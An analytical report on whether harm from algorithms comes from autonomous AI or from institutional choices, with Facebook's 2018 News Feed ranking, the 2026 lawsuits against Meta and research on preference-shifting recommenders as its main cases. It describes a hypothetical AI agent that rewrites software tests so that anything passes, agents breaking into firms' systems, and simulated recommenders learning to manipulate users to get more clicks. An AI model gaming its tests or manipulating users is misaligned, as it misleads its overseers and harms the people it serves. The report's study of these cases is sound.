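# Autonomous AI or institutional control: who decides when algorithms act

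## What the two claims say

Companies and public agencies use algorithms (step-by-step procedures that a computer carries out) to order news feeds, settle benefit claims, drive cars and, more recently, do long stretches of office work. Critics disagree about the danger. Some make what this report calls the "autonomy claim", that AI systems act in ways people can no longer oversee. Others make the "institutional claim", that companies and governments control people through algorithms and that talk of autonomous machines hides this.

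Philosophers have tended to treat the two issues separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, for example, lists automated decisions as one debate and places machine autonomy among more abstract notions. But a single system can raise both issues.

The strongest form of the autonomy claim requires a system that picks its own steps, works faster than people can follow, and aims at an objective that captures only part of what people want. The system does not have to be conscious or malicious. The harm may be complete before anyone understands it. Suppose an engineer tells an AI system to make some software pass its tests, and the system rewrites the tests so that anything passes. The engineer did not ask for this or predict it, and if the system works through the night, she finds out in the morning at the earliest.

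In its strongest form, the institutional claim is that, however complicated the software may be, an organisation picked it, set its objective, decided which errors to tolerate and kept the power to switch it off, while the people affected had none of these powers. For example, a retailer buys scheduling software and sets it to minimise labour costs. Staff get their shifts at a day's notice, and when they complain, the manager tells them that the system makes the rota. That is true, but head office could change the setting the same day. The philosopher Luciano Floridi expressed the general idea in the title *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, where the initials stand for "Humanity At Large" rather than HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

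Both claims can be true of one event. Imagine a delivery firm that sets its dispatch software to shorten delivery times. The software learns from past trips to give the tightest routes to drivers who never refuse them, because this shortens delivery times most. No manager thought of this, and nobody wrote it into the code. In March an analyst notices that these drivers have most of the accidents and reports it. The firm likes its delivery times and leaves the software running. The autonomy claim describes what happened until March, and the institutional claim describes what happened from then on, because the firm knew and could have changed the setting.

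### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The disagreement is much older than today's AI systems. On 27 December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), lectured at a scientific meeting in Chicago. *Science* published an adapted version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). American industry was automating quickly at the time. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, US manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in use in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

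Wiener disputed the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. He conceded that perhaps people cannot, in principle, build a machine whose behaviour they would never come to understand. But understanding takes time, and the machine may finish its task first, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver finds the brake.

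A working off switch does not solve this problem, because an operator who lacks timely information does not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because the limbs send back no signals about their position, even though the muscles and motor nerves may be sound.

Wiener used IBM's checkers programs as evidence. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each legal move by multiplying quantities such as pieces gained and mobility by fixed weights and adding the results, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine does the same, but from time to time it stops playing, goes through the record of earlier games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a machine could beat the person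 who had programmed it, although it remained clumsy in the end game. He concluded that these machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. The example is weak support for that conclusion, since a programmer who loses to his own program can still turn it off. But it does show that a person can know the learning rule perfectly and still not know what move the machine will make next.

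Wiener thought the serious danger arose when people gave such a machine a badly stated purpose. A machine that was to conduct a nuclear war could not learn from real ones, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules even if the country did not survive. He also described a man who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people who use machines they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* recounts that he had made much the same point a decade earlier, in a 1949 essay that the *New York Times* requested and then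 turned down.

Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Samuel worked at IBM and had unusual standing in the argument because he had built a checkers program himself. A photograph accompanying Burck's 1964 *Fortune* feature, *Will the computer outwit man?*, shows him playing "Samuel Checkers" at the controls of an IBM 7090 in 1959.

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" under rules the programmer also specified. The machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. In Samuel's view, anyone who denies this must believe either in magic or that the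 human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

Two years later, Joseph Weizenbaum, who went on to write the early chatbot ELIZA, lent support to this suspicion of machine "intentions". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) recounts that he published a short article about a simple strategy for gomoku, a board game resembling go. He cared much less about the strategy itself than about the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" it created and how readily players mistook a simple procedure for intelligent play.

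Samuel was surely right that his program had no will, but most of Wiener's argument does not require one. The problem is Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions. The programmer supplies the aim of winning and the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the weights the program arrives at or the particular moves it makes. These follow from his instructions, but nobody is warned of them unless somebody has worked them out beforehand. Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical humans omits a third possibility, that an ordinary mechanism takes steps its maker did not foresee and is too slow to correct. Wiener went beyond his evidence when he likened intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, because slaves have purposes of their own and nothing in the checkers example suggests that the machine had any.

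Wiener had also made the institutional claim himself in an earlier book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. There he discusses an idea from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed his work in *Le Monde* in 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would predict how populations behave and so allow the state to outplay everyone else. Wiener feared that one person or "a block of human beings" would use this machine to increase their control over everybody else. He thought the machine itself was far too crude to seize control. A few pages later he argued that a bureau or corporation that uses people as cogs is also a machine, made of flesh and blood, and that people who entrust their decisions to it run the same risks. Between these two passages, he warned that a machine that learns would not necessarily decide as people would have, and he evidently saw no contradiction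 between the two views.

Samuel (1981) later contrasted the early Wiener with the late one. Commenting on an older Wiener paper about automatic machinery, he quoted with approval the judgment that the dangers of the machine are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He found the Wiener of 1960 "almost paranoid" and accused those who took the same view of "flaying the computer for man's failings". But by Samuel's own account, the early Wiener had been calm because he believed computers would always remain far simpler than brains, and Samuel conceded in the same comments that the gap was closing. He asserted that the conclusion still held but did not explain why it should hold without that premise.

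### Autonomy, control and oversight

Part of the trouble in 1960 was that "will" and "intention" had several meanings. People can give a system an objective, which is a quantity or task, by building, training or instructing the system to achieve it. The system has autonomy of means when it pursues that objective through steps that nobody specified, and autonomy of ends when it pursues an objective that nobody gave it.

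A learning checkers program has autonomy of means. The law-journal article *Can Computers Make Contracts?* describes the same property when it distinguishes automatic machines from autonomous ones, which can learn from experience, modify the instructions in their own programs and even devise new ones. The checkers program has no autonomy of ends, because it cannot decide to stop trying to win. *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019) applies this test to software that makes pictures. The software has no choice but to generate them, whereas a human artist can give up art. The border between means and ends is not always clear. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener thought that a chess machine that can learn might change without notice into one that does a completely different task if its builders had not fixed the rules of chess as constraints.

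Institutional control is an organisation's power over people, exercised through an algorithm that it chose, configured and could change. The ability to change the algorithm is an important condition. The critic Lewis Mumford wrote in the 1960s of a "megamachine", which Hong glosses as technocracy plus bureaucracy, and believed that even the managers who ran it were losing control of it. If he was right about a given organisation, that organisation still has power over people but no longer has control in the sense used here. Engineers commonly assumed the opposite, that whoever holds the tool controls it. In a magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the computer scientist Robert Fano compared the computer to a knife, which can be used for eating or for killing. The comparison works for a program that applies a fixed rule, but less well for one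 that learns, because a knife does not select what it cuts.

Human oversight is a person's ability to see what a system does, understand it, and stop or change it in time. Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. Wiener's ataxia patient has working muscles but lacks the information needed to control them. An official who sees a risk score without the reasons for it has information but little understanding. A claimant who receives a wrong demand for money may see the error at once and understand it better than anyone in the office that sent it, but still have no way to stop the demand.

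### How the systems work

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting the user's reactions. It first gathers candidates, for instance every recent post by a user's contacts. A statistical model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it or hide it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 5. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.25, while a post with a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a comment scores 0.45 and ranks first. If the company lowers the weight of a comment to 1, the scores become 0.21 and 0.13, and the order reverses. People at the company choose the weights, but not which post a particular user sees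 first.

Public agencies use two main forms of automated decision-making, in which software makes, or largely makes, a decision about a person. In one, officials write the rule. The program compares a claimant's declared income with another agency's records, calculates what the claimant should have received and generates a letter. Anyone with access to the rule can inspect every step, and the same mistake recurs in every case that fits it. In the other form, a model learns from past cases which features were associated with error or fraud. It gives each new claim a risk score, and an official checks claims that score above a threshold. Officials choose the training cases, the permitted features and the threshold, while the model calculates how much each feature counts.

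An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools such as code and web access to carry out a task over many steps. Someone gives it an instruction in ordinary words. The model, which has learned from large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation, writes the next action, such as a command to open a file. Other software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes another action. This loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, shapes the model's general behaviour through training. The deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, chooses the task, the agent's passwords and permissions, and how closely anyone monitors it. Neither writes the individual steps. The agents that broke into other firms' systems in 2026 worked this way.

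### Six questions for each case

In cases like these, six questions help people resist the temptation to pick a culprit and then look for evidence to match: who set the objective, who chose the particular action, who could see it in time, who could stop it, who bore the consequences, and who had to answer for it. Broadly, an action that nobody foresaw supports the autonomy claim, while a choice that someone could have reversed supports the institutional claim.

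In the delivery example, the firm set the objective and could also withdraw it, which favours the institutional claim. If the software had begun to pursue something other than delivery times, that would have pointed to autonomy of ends, the most alarming version of the autonomy claim. But the software found the trick with the compliant drivers by itself, and that choice of action supports the autonomy claim even though the objective was entirely the firm's. If a manager had written a rule to the same effect, the software would have done little more than carry out the manager's decision.

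Wiener asked whether anyone could see the action in time, and the answer often depends on dates. Before the analyst's report, the firm may have had no practical way to notice the pattern, or it may have had accident figures that nobody read. Only the first possibility supports the autonomy claim, because in the second the firm could have chosen to look. Whether the firm could stop the software separates the two claims more clearly. A firm that can change a setting and chooses not to is exercising control. Oversight would have failed in the way Wiener described if the software had acted too quickly for anyone to intervene, or if no one had known how to change it without breaking the service.

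Who bears the loss is weaker evidence about the cause, but it is good evidence about motives. Wiener's factory owner pays for his own bottles, so he has a strong reason to correct the machine once he understands it. The delivery firm's drivers suffer the injuries, while the firm benefits from faster deliveries. When others bear the harm, an organisation can leave a known fault alone, which strengthens the institutional claim.

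When the question is who must answer for a harm, an organisation that could have acted has an obvious interest in describing its software as autonomous. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener warned that a man who throws his responsibility on the machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". The excuse is sometimes valid, because no particular person could have foreseen or prevented the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Whether a case contains one depends on who could see the action and who could stop it.

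## Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed ranking

Between 2018 and 2021, Facebook went through something similar to the imaginary delivery firm with the compliant drivers, and many of its internal memos about it later became public. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described them in the *Wall Street Journal*. The memos concern News Feed, the scroll of posts, photos and links that Facebook (whose parent company is now called Meta) assembles separately for each user. Nearly three billion people used Facebook at the time, and they spent most of their time there in the feed. In 2020, the company earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue by selling advertisers the attention of people using Facebook and Instagram.

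### How Facebook scored a post

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, a public explanation by three Facebook managers, called the ranking system "incredibly complex, with many layers". Descriptions like this encourage people to treat recommender systems as black boxes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* objects that outsiders in fact know a good deal about how they operate, and the central calculation is short. It is the usual weighted sum, where *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction and *w* is the weight that Facebook gives it:

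score = *w*(like) × *p*(like) + *w*(angry) × *p*(angry) + *w*(comment) × *p*(comment) + …

In 2018 Facebook based its News Feed ranking weights on a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report that a like earned a post one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a "significant" comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

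Suppose Facebook has shown two posts to 1,000 people each. The first drew only 100 likes, worth one point each, and the second drew only 40 angry reactions, worth five points each. If the model predicts that the next user will behave like the earlier ones, it gives the first post a 10% chance of a like and the second a 4% chance of an angry reaction. Multiplying these probabilities by the points gives scores of 0.10 and 0.20, so the second post ranks higher even though fewer than half as many people responded to it. If angry reactions had a weight of zero, the second post would score zero and the first would rank higher. The two posts tie at a weight of 2.5. Someone at Facebook has to choose a weight above or below that, and they can't determine which weight is right from data about what users click on.

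Comments earned more points than emoji reactions. Seven significant comments would earn 210 points, more than either post in the example, whether the commenters liked the post or hated it. In 2018 BuzzFeed published "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

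The five-point weight for emoji reactions attracted the most public attention. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a *Washington Post* article based on internal documents, date the weight to 2017 and stress that it favoured provocative posts. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the article dwelt on anger although "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" carried the same weight. The objection is fair about the company's intentions, since nobody set out to reward anger in particular. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger emotional response than a like (Nieman Lab, 2021). But a formula that weights all strong emotions equally will reward anger whenever anger is the easiest emotion to provoke.

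### Why Facebook changed the objective

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the News Feed would favour posts that led to interaction. He said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends and family. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on the site.

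The company had another reason for the change, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the number of personal posts had been dropping for years. Staff feared users might eventually leave. Metz, who reported on the documents for CNN in 2021, wrote that Facebook came up with the plan quickly in December 2017. In 2020 one of its data scientists recalled that teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined".

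The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved.

Facebook hoped one measure would serve both aims, since people who talk to their friends might be happier and come back more often. The points, however, recorded only that an interaction had taken place. Wiener worried about badly stated purposes like this one, but unlike his factory owner, Facebook could count a bitter argument as a success and sell advertising beside it.

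### What the company's researchers found

The first warnings came in the summer of 2018, when many users told Facebook's data scientists in repeated surveys that their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking seemed to reward divisive material disproportionately and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists cited his complaints in a memo and wrote that the company's approach had caused "unhealthy side effects" in politics and news. They put much of the blame on the weight given to reshares, among which they found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent".

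An internal report from April 2019 described the effect on political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% after the change, and blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Another 2019 report, summarised by Nieman Lab, found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry emoji dominated many pages.

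The memos also recorded some benefits. Material from close contacts was more trustworthy than material from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed these gains.

Much of this evidence is testimony from people who wanted more traffic, and politicians have reason to blame an algorithm for their own incivility. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed, so the figure is weak evidence of the ranking's effect.

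Outside researchers have since studied the change with other data. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compared ranking changes made in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and found that the 2018 one changed the make-up of users' feeds the most. Its effect on the proportion of political posts was "immediate, massive, and sustained". The change pushed down pages in general, but the study suggests that controversial material survived because it naturally provokes the kind of interaction Facebook was rewarding. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) is more cautious. It found the 2018 weights broadly consistent with trends in how people engaged with news. But Facebook reduced several weights in 2020, especially the one for reshares, and the study found the later trends hard to reconcile with that reduction. The weights probably explain part of what happened, but experiments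 are needed to test whether the feeds also changed anyone's opinions.

These findings partly support the autonomy claim. Nobody at Facebook decided that Polish parties should become nastier, and nobody chose which angry post a given user would see. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said the platform had become so complex that Facebook did not understand how the change might backfire. But party staff, not the software, wrote the insults. They watched which posts did well, worked out what the ranking rewarded and supplied more of it. A far simpler formula with the same weights could have had much the same effect, because the parties only needed to see the results.

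### Which fixes Facebook adopted

After the researchers reported the problem, any fix depended on the people who could change the weights. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach a user who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Facebook's integrity team, which worked to improve the quality and trustworthiness of content, later concentrated on a component called "downstream MSI". This component raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore appear near the top of a user's feed because it was likely to start an argument among strangers several reshares away.

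Early tests showed that weakening this component reduced the spread of false material about health and civic affairs. Facebook made the change for those two subjects in spring 2020, and it was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the fix to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could "go broad". She reported his condition as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

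By April 2020, Facebook's data scientists had been reporting for well over a year that MSI rewarded outrage and falsehood. Requiring that a fix not reduce MSI made any correction depend on the disputed measure itself. The condition could be defended if MSI really measured how much good Facebook did its users, because a fall in MSI would then have been a harm in itself.

Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. In August 2021, nearly three years after Peretti's email, the company announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president who oversaw ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits.

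Backstrom also said that any algorithm risks promoting objectionable content, because people will exploit whatever it optimises, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No". He added, correctly, that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The researchers had made a narrower claim than the one Stone rejected, that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be more divisive on Facebook, and neither man disputed that in his reply.

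The change mostly harmed people who had no say over the ranking weights. Users got feeds that many of them liked less. Publishers lost readers, and the local news site Topix lost 53% of its traffic in half a year. The effect on content was accidental in 2018, but by April 2020 the company knew about it, had a tested remedy for part of it, and had reserved the right to refuse a wider one if engagement suffered. From then on, the case supports the claim of institutional control far better than the claim of autonomous AI. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) suggests that this was not the only such refusal.

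### The verdicts against Meta in 2026

The 2026 court cases mostly concern harm to young people and false statements to users rather than the 2018 weights, but they show how far courts will hold a company responsible for the design of its feed.

In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman, known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. The trial was the first of several meant to guide the settlement of thousands of similar claims. The second ended before opening statements, after Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs in October and Snap, the last remaining defendant,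 settled on 2 November. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling also spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view. Keeping such documents private is a real loss, because outsiders would know little about the 2018 change without them.

New Mexico has won three times against Meta. On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled the public about its platforms' risks to children. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that states have traditionally used against problems like polluted waterways. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) quotes him comparing the platforms' effects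 to factory smoke, which harms people who never go near the factory. Under a five-year decree, he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, limit teenagers' monthly use of Facebook and Instagram, and restrict notifications.

According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), Biedscheid repeatedly said he could not order Meta to change its algorithm or restrict infinite scroll and autoplay because of the First Amendment and Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. Meta will have to pay for the harm if the ruling survives the company's planned appeal, but it still decides how the feed ranks posts.

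The third New Mexico case is closer to the subject of the 2018 memos. In September a jury found that Meta had wilfully misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, counts 43,899,720 violations, or about $219 billion at $5,000 each. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion. Meta said it would appeal. Even here, the company was liable for what it had told users about its platform, not for how it ranked their posts.

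On 26 August, Meta reached its largest settlement, resolving the claims of 52 attorneys general several days into a trial in California and one day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the headline figure as $17.1 billion, while *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion. Of that, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta also agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers, which a judge may not have the power to order.

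### The European Commission's findings

European regulators have fewer doubts about their power over ranking. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On 10 July 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, to make its recommendations less focused on engagement. That last demand concerns the ranking objective, which the judge in New Mexico felt unable to change.

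The finding is preliminary, and the case was still open at the end of November 2026. Meta disputes the finding and may reply to the evidence. The Commission may also have overreached. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the legal basis is contestable and the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

In November the Commission went further with TikTok. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) quotes its complaint that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image. Among other remedies, the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, which would set its weight in the formula to zero, and rely more on what users say they want. TikTok can still contest the finding.

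In April 2024, the Commission opened a separate investigation of Meta that covers the visibility of political content on Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reported on 30 November that this part of the investigation was continuing, and it has not yet produced a decision. Of all the proceedings against the company, it is the closest to what Facebook's data scientists were writing about in 2018.

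## Whether feeds change what their users think and want

Facebook's 2018 ranking changes altered what political parties posted, and may also have changed the people who read the posts. Some computer scientists argue that a feed can get more clicks by changing its users. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that a system that maximises clicks can learn what each user likes and supply more of it, but can do better by changing what users like, so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable than others, and concluded that such systems push users towards the extremes.

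He repeated the claim in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he wrote that these algorithms "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". He was tentative about the social effects, which he said "may be contributing" to polarisation. But he presented the manipulation as fact, citing only a *Wired* article he had co-written.

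A feed that did this would have autonomy of means but not of ends, because it would be doing what its owner had asked for, like the machine in Wiener's bottle factory.

### When changing the user pays

The argument depends on how far ahead the system looks. Suppose a feed can show a user two kinds of item. Neutral items earn an average of 0.5 clicks a session and leave the user's tastes alone. Persuasive items earn only 0.3 clicks a session at first, but after three sessions of them the user's tastes have changed, and the user then clicks 0.8 times a session. Over *n* sessions, where *n* is at least three, the totals are:

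neutral items: 0.5*n*

persuasive items: (3 × 0.3) + 0.8(*n* − 3) = 0.8*n* − 1.5

After four sessions, showing neutral items, which leaves the user alone, is ahead by 2 clicks to 1.7. The two policies tie at five sessions, with 2.5 clicks each. Over ten sessions, changing the user earns 6.5 clicks and showing neutral items earns 5.

A "myopic" recommender, which counts only the clicks in the current session, compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows neutral items forever. A recommender that also counts later clicks can accept three poor sessions to get more clicks afterwards. Engineers can build one with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. They set the weight of later clicks with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A click in the next session counts γ times as much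 as a click now, a click in the session after that γ² times as much, and so on.

If the sessions continue indefinitely, neutral items are worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and persuasive items are worth (0.3 + 0.5γ³)/(1 − γ). The persuasive items are worth more once γ³ exceeds 0.4, or γ exceeds about 0.74. An engineer might raise γ from 0.7 to 0.8 for a good reason, such as discouraging clickbait that drives people away. In this example, even with no reference to persuasion in the code, that adjustment would also switch the feed from neutral items to persuasive ones that change its users.

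The argument applies to real users only if what they see changes their tastes and the change makes them click more. The system also has to detect the extra clicks, although they come several sessions later and are mixed up with the effects of everything else going on in users' lives. The increase may be tiny compared with what a feed can gain by getting better at showing people things they already like.

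A feed can also change people without any planning. If persuasive items earned 0.6 clicks from the start, a recommender that maximized only immediate clicks would show nothing else, and the user's tastes would change as a side effect. An outside observer would see the same items and the same changed user whether or not the recommender had planned the change.

### Simulated users

Researchers have tested the argument on simulated users, whose tastes they can observe directly. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a system can start to exploit its influence on users by accident. They pointed out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. If training rewards only immediate results, an incentive to change the users may exist but stay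 "hidden", because the system never learns to act on it. They wanted to find out what would reveal this incentive.

The first experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its score in the current round should therefore not cooperate, and ordinary training almost always produced that result. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the programs often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward. Programs that had cooperated earlier now scored well because of it, so the procedure copied them.

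Krueger and colleagues also built a small news recommender. In this simulation, showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article interested them more. The researchers stress that some drift was therefore inevitable. Population-based training made the mix of users change faster and their interests change faster and further. The researchers tried rotating the programs among separate groups of users, so that no program could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

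Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, deliberately gave their recommender a long horizon. It offered each simulated user 30 political articles in a row, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user, for instance, had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This rule greatly simplifies a real finding that people who see many opposing views on social media can become more polarised.

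The recommender learned to exploit the rule. With a left-wing user, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, and mostly showed them articles that suited their existing views. As in the ten-session example, the recommender gave up early clicks to get more later, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

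But the strategy got only slightly more clicks than a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because the learning algorithm kept settling on a harmful strategy when a mostly harmless one did about as well. It also means that a company in this simulated world could have banned the harmful strategy and lost very few clicks.

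In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. The planning recommender got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71 on their scale, and moved users a long way from their original tastes, towards tastes that made their choices less random. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same choices by users' original tastes, the myopic recommender scored 1.99 and the planning one −0.08, so the planning recommender's users ended up choosing things that their earlier selves would have thought worthless.

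The researchers also trained a planning recommender with a penalty for serving users badly, judged by their original tastes or by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper calls this engagement "slightly lower", but most companies that sell advertising would consider the drop significant.

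These simulations show that ordinary learning algorithms can find a way to change users if one exists, but not that one exists for real people, because the researchers wrote changeable tastes into the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender that plans ahead would act on the incentive to change users. They also noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on people's preferences occurs in practice.

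### Whether deployed feeds plan ahead

Russell's argument applies to a deployed feed only if the feed, or the way the company develops it, takes later clicks into account. The basic News Feed formula scored one post at a time, which is close to the myopic recommender. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders have traditionally worked this way, although researchers at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere have increasingly used reinforcement learning to raise long-term engagement.

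Kasirzadeh and Evans go further and write that Facebook and other major platforms have begun to build reinforcement learning into their systems. The Facebook work they cite is more modest than this suggests. One paper presents general-purpose software for reinforcement learning, and the other deals with how often to deliver a product to users. A system that learns whether to send someone a notification does look ahead, but this is very different from planning what that person will believe a month later.

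A company can also introduce a long horizon through its own testing. Facebook's tests of its 2018 ranking, for instance, tracked daily users as well as comments. Staff who test several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the one with the best figures are doing by hand roughly what population-based training does automatically. If one version made its users spend more time on the feed, it would do well in the test, and staff could adopt it without knowing why it did. This is speculation, but it means that a feed with a myopic formula could still be selected for its long-term effects on users. The company would have chosen the measure and the length of the test, but none of its staff would have designed the selection process to change users.

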